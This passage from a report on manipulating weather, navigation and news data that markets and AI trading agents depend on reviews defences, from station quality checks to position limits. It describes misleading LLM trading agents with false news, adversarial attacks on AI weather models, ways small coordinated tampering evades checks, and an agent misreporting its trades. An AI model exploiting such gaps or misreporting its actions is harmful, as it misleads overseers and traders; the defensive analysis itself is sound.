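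There is no known case of anyone tampering with a weather station to win a contract on a registered American exchange. Identity checks may deter people, tampering may have gone undetected, or few people may have tried. The Paris and Bitcoin cases happened on an unregistered platform, so they are poor evidence against self-certification as American exchanges practise it.

The stronger objection is that the CFTC rarely uses its powers over contracts that are already listed. In January 2025 it asked an exchange to suspend trading in two sports contracts during a review. The exchange refused, and the CFTC took no action to bar the contracts. As of June 2026, it had not begun any review under the special rule since its leadership changed, according to the Congressional Research Service. That rule doesn't cover temperature contracts, so to act on one the CFTC would have to accuse an exchange of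 a false certification or of breaking a core principle. It is not known to have done either over a weather contract.

Requiring exchanges to publish their assessment of each settlement source could help without slowing the listing of contracts. Exchanges' filings are public, but exchanges can ask the CFTC to keep parts of them confidential. Meteorologists and amateur weather watchers could use the published assessments to point out a thermometer that is easy to tamper with before anyone bet on its readings. In Paris, the same kinds of people noticed the false readings within hours.

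## Which defences work, and against what?

Most defences in use today compare one source with others, which is how weather enthusiasts spotted the false Paris readings. Comparison works well against a large error in one place, but poorly against small changes spread over many sources or a news story that nobody can check yet. Defences closer to the trade mostly don't detect false data, but they can limit the losses it causes.

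### At the source

Météo-France's technicians inspected the Charles de Gaulle station only after the readings looked wrong. An inspection can support a criminal complaint, but by then the bets have paid out. Locks and fences would make tampering harder in the first place, but a thermometer has to be open to the air, so no enclosure can protect it completely. A camera might help more, because it could show who had been near the instrument, which is the evidence missing in Paris. Weather services would have to pay for these defences, although they run many stations and earn nothing from the bets.

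Satellite navigation has better protection. A receiver works out its position from the satellites' messages, which give their orbits and clocks, and from the time each signal takes to arrive. Since July 2025 Galileo, the EU's navigation system, has let receivers verify the messages through a service called OSNMA. Each satellite broadcasts a code with its message and releases the key for checking it a little later, when it is too late for a forger to use the key. The receiver also has to know roughly what time it is, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025). Otherwise it might accept old messages that have been recorded and replayed.

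The European Space Agency (ESA) tested OSNMA, Galileo's free authentication service, at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the authorities deliberately broadcast false signals. Receivers with OSNMA could tell genuine messages from altered ones, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). Many receivers need only a software update to use it. All newly registered EU trucks and buses have had to carry it since December 2025, and Romania requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

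OSNMA does not verify the signal's travel time, so a false signal could carry a genuine message and still produce a wrong position. A second Galileo service will close much of that gap by encrypting the part of the signal that receivers use for timing. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The EU plans to validate the service in 2027.

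Jamming can also make authentication fail when nobody is spoofing. Finnish researchers recorded real interference in eastern Estonia that was too weak to make the receiver lose the satellites completely, but some authentication checks failed. Their summary appears in *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), from RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation. Other field tests found OSNMA fairly robust to interference. Near the Strait of Hormuz, though, where jamming is widespread, a failed check would be weak evidence that anyone was sending false positions.

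OSNMA protects a ship's receiver from outsiders. For oil traders, the larger gap is that it doesn't stop a shipowner from deliberately broadcasting a false position, because AIS messages carry no proof of where the ship is. Satellite images and radar remain the better check on sanctioned tankers.

#### Signed news and prices

A publisher can attach a digital signature to a story that becomes invalid if the text is changed. That would defeat the altered headlines in Rizvani and colleagues' experiment, where look-alike letters were inserted after publication. An exchange could also sign its prices, which would expose changes made by a hacker or broker before the prices reached a trading program. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to images and other files. No published experiment seems to have tested signed news with trading agents.

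A signature proves who issued a story, not that the story is true. In the Emulex hoax, Internet Wire published the fake press release, so its signature would have been valid. To reject the release, a program would have had to require Emulex's own signature. Signatures would have helped more in 2013, when the hackers controlled the Associated Press's Twitter account but probably not its news wire. They would have helped little in April 2025, when CNBC and Reuters passed on the tariff rumour under their own names.

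Wang and Saxena argue that only provenance and the agent's own market data can separate a fabricated report from genuine breaking news of the same form. But a strict rule against unsigned news would also exclude eyewitnesses, small local outlets and anyone else who reports an event before the large publishers do, and a grain trader may need those sources.

### In the data

Weather services designed their quality checks to find broken instruments, but the checks can also catch tampering, because a tampered instrument often looks broken. *Quality Control Methods for the North Carolina Environment and Climate Observing Network* (2021) describes four automatic checks that run twice an hour. They test whether a reading is within a possible range, fits the trend, agrees with other sensors at the station, and agrees with nearby stations.

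The Paris jump of 15 April would have passed some of these checks, because 21.9°C is an ordinary spring temperature. *Vernier* (2026), an AI model of local weather, accepts any temperature from 200 to 330 kelvin (about −73°C to 57°C). Comparing temperature with humidity might not have helped either. If air warms without gaining moisture, its relative humidity falls, as it did in Paris, but its dew point, the temperature at which it would become saturated, stays the same. *Vernier* rejects a dew point only if it is more than half a degree above the temperature, and warming the air raises the temperature further above the dew point.

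A trend check might have caught a five-degree rise in 12 minutes. A comparison with nearby stations almost certainly would have, since none of them had recorded it.

#### How a neighbour check works

*WeatherReal* (2024), a set of station data for testing weather models, checks each reading against stations within 300 km whose elevation differs by less than 500 metres. It divides these into four quadrants by direction and uses up to two from each, so that stations on one side don't dominate. It needs at least three neighbours, and flags a reading that fails two thirds of the comparisons.

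NOAA uses a more elaborate version. It uses nearby readings to estimate what a station should report, and the station's actual reading fails if it differs from that estimate by more than a threshold.

The threshold determines what the check misses. Suppose honest readings at a station typically differ from the estimate by 1°C, and the service flags differences above 4°C. It would catch a five-degree jump and almost never flag an honest reading. It would miss a half-degree manipulation, which can be enough to change who wins a temperature bet. A 1°C threshold would still miss the half-degree manipulation on most days and, if the differences follow a bell curve, would also flag about a third of honest readings.

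Small tampering is easier to find if it continues. If daily differences typically vary by 1°C and are independent, their 16-day average typically varies by only 0.25°C, so a constant half-degree error starts to stand out. Averaging doesn't expose a small false reading on one chosen day. NOAA also marks a station as failed if it has failed any check 75% of the time over the past week, and keeps it marked until the rate drops below 25%. That rule finds broken stations, but a half-hour jump on a single evening would leave the failure rate far below 75%.

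Coordinated changes are harder to detect, because the neighbouring stations no longer show the true weather. *WeatherReal* describes an abrupt change in air pressure at one station that was kept in the data because all eight neighbours showed the same pattern. This rule correctly keeps readings when a real weather system passes over, but it would also accept a false change shared by all the stations. A similar problem occurred by accident in the United States in 2005, when poor wind readings from dense local networks passed both NOAA's quality flags and the neighbour check in a national forecasting model, probably because nearby stations had the same fault.

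Such rules would be even less likely to catch the tiny alterations in the GenCast experiments. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the rules are hand-written to catch natural errors, not changes calculated to do the most damage.

#### Where neighbours don't help

A neighbour check also requires enough nearby stations. *WeatherReal* and *HadISD* (2012), a global archive of station records, skip the check where fewer than three suitable stations exist. *An operational framework to automatically evaluate the quality of weather observations* (2022), an Australian method for judging privately owned stations, needs at least two official stations within 200 km. A remote farming district may have too few stations to expose a false reading this way.

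How well a comparison between neighbouring stations works depends as much on the type of weather as on the distance between them. *HadISD* notes that the check works well for temperature and pressure, which vary smoothly between stations, but less well for storms and heavy local rain. This supports the suspicion that nearby gauges would not have exposed the Colorado farmers quickly. Parametric drought insurance therefore needs another safeguard, such as a satellite or radar estimate of rainfall.

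Checks of this kind remove little data, partly because most are lenient. *Vernier* compares station readings with HRRR, an American weather analysis, and its quality control removes little except wind data. The remaining data comes from 59,535 stations, most run by volunteers or regional networks, with airports supplying under 5%. A private network like The Weather Company's therefore gives a checker far more neighbouring stations to compare than the official stations alone would, but nobody supervises each instrument closely. The comparison with HRRR also isn't fully independent, because HRRR draws on station readings.

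Strict checks can reject accurate readings. Decaying thunderstorms occasionally produce a heat burst, a sudden rise of several degrees at night that may affect one station and miss the next. An exchange that automatically discarded isolated jumps would sometimes pay the wrong side of a bet even though nobody had tampered with the reading.

#### Removing the attacked sensors

A system could also try to work out which sensors are giving false readings and continue with the rest. Taking the median of all readings does this crudely, and it fails once more than half of them are false. Programs that learn what normal data looks like don't need most readings to be true, but Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that an attacker can defeat them by replacing the true readings with a different sequence that is also normal. For a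 weather station, this might be a mild afternoon in place of a hot one.

Fang and colleagues add a step that predicts what each sensor should report now from earlier readings it has accepted, and removes sensors whose readings are too far from the prediction. In their vehicle-tracking experiments, this worked about as well as knowing which sensors were false. Defending against an attacker who understood the method required extra checks, which made the estimates slightly worse when there was no attack.

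The program has to learn from data that nobody has tampered with. Weather is also harder to predict from one moment to the next than a car's path, so the tolerance would have to be wider, and a change within it would go undetected. Nobody appears to have tested the method on weather stations.

### In the model

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered data while it learns. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the standard definition. For each training example x with correct answer y, the method looks for the change δ that increases the model's error most, within a size limit ε. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average of these worst errors:

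minimise, over models f, the average of max (|δ| ≤ ε) error(f(x + δ), y)

Adversarial training attacks the model at every training step, so it takes a lot of computation for a large weather model. It worked well for Heinrich and colleagues' German wind forecasts and much less well for share prices, and in both cases it made the model less accurate on unmanipulated data. It also gives no guarantee, because researchers can only report that the attacks they tried failed, and a stronger one may succeed.

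Certified robustness guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same for any input change smaller than a given radius. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a yes-or-no model gives the same answer with probability p, the guaranteed radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. Suppose a model predicts whether tomorrow's high will exceed 25°C, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the answer is yes 90% of the time. The guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64°C.

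The guarantee is less useful for models with many inputs, because the radius limits the combined size of all the changes. If a weather model took in a million temperatures and the changes were spread evenly, the guarantee would cover only 0.64 ÷ √1,000,000, or less than a thousandth of a degree each. The GenCast attack changed values by far more than that. Adding more noise would increase the radius but blur the forecast. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the forecast was right before the inputs were changed.

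*Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, concludes that certified robustness is still far from ready for wide use in securing AI. Imgrund and colleagues say no certified weather model exists.

#### Testing with faulty sensors

An easier step is to test a model on faulty data before anyone relies on it, as Windmann and colleagues did with eight kinds of sensor fault. They divided each model's error under a fault by its error on clean data, so a score of 2 means the fault doubled the error. They judged each model by its highest score.

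The same study also compared several ways of making the models more robust. Adversarial training and training on randomly altered data reduced the damage most for forecasts of Beijing's air quality and a wind turbine's output, where noise was usually the most harmful fault. For Californian motorway traffic, where missing or frozen readings did the most harm, adversarial training made the score worse, while training on other artificial faults helped. Averaging several models lowered the error most consistently, but no method helped across all the data sets and measures.

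A firm has to know which faults to expect, and a manipulator can choose a different one. Windmann and colleagues say that their scores cannot certify a model as safe. A good score shows that a model can cope with ordinary faults, but not that it would resist a change designed to mislead it.

#### Checking against physics

A forecaster could also compare the AI model's forecast with that of a physics-based model, and might do so only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, to save computing time. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this check misses a storm hidden by an attack. Their altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan showed nothing extreme on land, so it would not have triggered the check.

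Running both the AI and physics-based models every time would solve this problem, and centres like ECMWF already do so. The main difficulty is then deciding what to do when the models disagree. AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones, so a disagreement doesn't show which forecast is wrong, let alone that anyone has tampered with the data. Both models may also start from the same altered estimate of the atmosphere, and nobody has tested whether the alteration would affect the physics-based forecast.

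Comparing two models can still help a trader who doesn't know why they disagree. If one forecasts a windy Thursday across Germany and the other a calm one, the trader can reduce the position and wait for the next forecast.

Imgrund and colleagues also consider using only trusted data sources, as a military forecaster might. This would remove many opportunities for tampering, but it would make forecasts less accurate even on days without an attack, and a determined attacker might still compromise a trusted source.

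### The arithmetic of false alarms

Manipulation is rare, which makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose a trading firm's feed contains 100,000 news items, of which 10 are fake. A filter that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine items will flag 9 fakes and about 1,000 genuine items, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs three minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 50 hours.

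| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine items | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | About 1,009 | About 98,991 | 100,000 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 genuine items. A claim that a filter catches 90% of fakes therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. Wang and Saxena argue that studies of defences should report how often attacks still succeed at a fixed false-alarm rate. The chi-square test for weather data has the same problem, because attacks on weather data are probably much rarer than fake news.

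A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If the two have the same error rates and both have to flag an item, together they would catch about 8 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag only about 10 genuine stories. But if both rely on writing style, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add little.

The firm could also check only the stories that would cause the agent to trade. If there were 500 of these, including all 10 fakes, the filter would produce 9 true alarms and about 5 false ones. The number of false alarms would probably be higher, since genuine stories that move prices look most like fakes. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine stories, there would be about 49 false alarms, which one person could still handle.

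### At the trade

#### Position limits

A limit on position size works whether or not anybody notices the false data. Wang and Saxena's agent typically put about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power into a trade after a false report. A limit of 10% of buying power would have kept each trade to $2,000. It would also make a crowd of agents less dangerous, because trading as much stock as investors sold in the Emulex collapse would take roughly 85,000 agents instead of about 10,000.

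A limit on the size of each trade reduces the profit on true news by the same share as the loss on false news. It also doesn't stop an agent from making the same mistake many times, so the agent needs a limit on its total position too. Ordinary code outside the language model should enforce both limits. In Na and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the agent that managed risk almost always succeeded, but text that misleads a model can't change a fixed rule in the order system.

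The EU already requires investment firms to have some of these defences. Ren and colleagues cite RTS 6, a set of technical rules under which firms must test trading algorithms, apply controls before each order, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The rules predate AI agents and don't cover private investors who connect an agent to their own account.

#### A person's approval

Asking a person to confirm unusual orders adds time and another judgement. Touchstone's executives, who had time to examine the fake takeover bid, soon found inconsistencies in it. But people also sold Emulex shares on false news and welcomed the tariff rumour. Someone who sees only the headline that misled the agent knows no more than the agent did, and someone who has to approve hundreds of orders a day will probably stop reading them.

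Having a person confirm trades is most useful for large or unusual orders, and when that person can call the company or check another source. It slows trading, which matters a lot to a trader who profits from news in the first seconds but very little to one who holds a position for weeks.

#### Second sources

A rule that requires two sources fails if one copied the other, as Reuters did when it cited CNBC on the tariff pause. It also fails if one person wrote both, as with the false articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment.

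A good second source gets its information in a different way from the first, like the satellite images that helped to expose the *Khat Shekan*. An electricity company could compare its weather service with another one, although two services that rely on the same station or the same global analysis could share an error. A second source also requires another subscription and adds some delay. It doesn't help when a trader has actually moved the price, because every feed will correctly report the new price. Averaging the settlement price has worked better in those cases.

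#### Records of decisions

Records help a firm find the false item and every later decision that relied on it, but they don't prevent a bad trade. In Ren and colleagues' invented Nvidia example, a time-stamped copy of the agent's inputs would contain a headline that the original feed did not. A log of the agent's memory would show which purchases relied on the false belief. The firm could then rerun each purchase decision with and without the headline to see whether the outcome changes.

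The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that led to the decision. The broker's records are better evidence. In the example, they show 2,800 shares, while the agent reports 3,000.

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need and found no study that kept them all. Even with records, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. In one test on failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. Reruns are also unreliable if the model answers differently each time or its supplier has updated it since the original run.

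Records can also deter manipulators by raising the chance of getting caught. Regulators used share-trading records against Woolcott, and prosecutors used order records against Coscia.

#### Trading halts

Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex only after the price had fallen to $43. Today American exchanges pause trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price stays outside a band around the recent average, usually 5% or 10% either side. Such a pause would probably have come while Emulex was still well above $80, the price at which Jakob had sold short, so his bet would not yet have made money. Whether it would have protected the other sellers depends on how quickly the company could have denied the story.

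The S&P 500 fell only about 1% after the 2013 tweet, less than the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt. Halts also stop honest people from selling, and they do little against a false story that takes days to disprove, such as a report of a failed harvest abroad.

Event contracts allow a different kind of pause, in which the exchange delays the payout. If Polymarket had withheld payment on the Paris bets while Météo-France examined the readings, the false temperature might never have earned anyone money. Honest winners would have had to wait, and Polymarket would have needed a rule, published in advance, for what to do if Météo-France could not determine whether the readings were accurate.

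### Matching defences to kinds of manipulation

In the table, "practice" marks a defence used on real data or in a live market, "laboratory" marks one tested in experiments, and "proposed" marks one with no known test against that kind of manipulation. A dash means the defence offers little or no protection. The labels show only how far testing has gone, so a tested defence may still have failed.

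| Defence | Tampered instrument | Altered forecast inputs | False ship positions | False news | Price pushed at settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the site | Practice | – | – | – | – |
| Locks and cameras | Proposed | – | – | – | – |
| Authenticated navigation signals | – | – | Practice, but not against the shipowner | – | – |
| Signed news and data feeds | – | Proposed | – | Proposed | – |
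| Range, trend and neighbour checks | Practice | Practice, for large errors | Practice | – | – |
| Removing attacked sensors | Laboratory, for vehicles | Proposed | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training | – | Laboratory | – | – | – |
| Certified robustness | – | Proposed | – | – | – |
| Comparison with a physics-based forecast | – | Proposed | – | – | – |
| Filters for machine-written text | – | – | – | Laboratory | – |
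| Independent second source | Practice | Proposed | Practice | Practice | – |
| Limits on position size | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| A person's approval | – | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | – |
| Records of orders and decisions | Practice | Proposed | Proposed | Practice | Practice |
| Trading halt or delayed payout | Proposed | – | – | Practice | Proposed |
| Settling on an average | Proposed | – | – | – | Practice |
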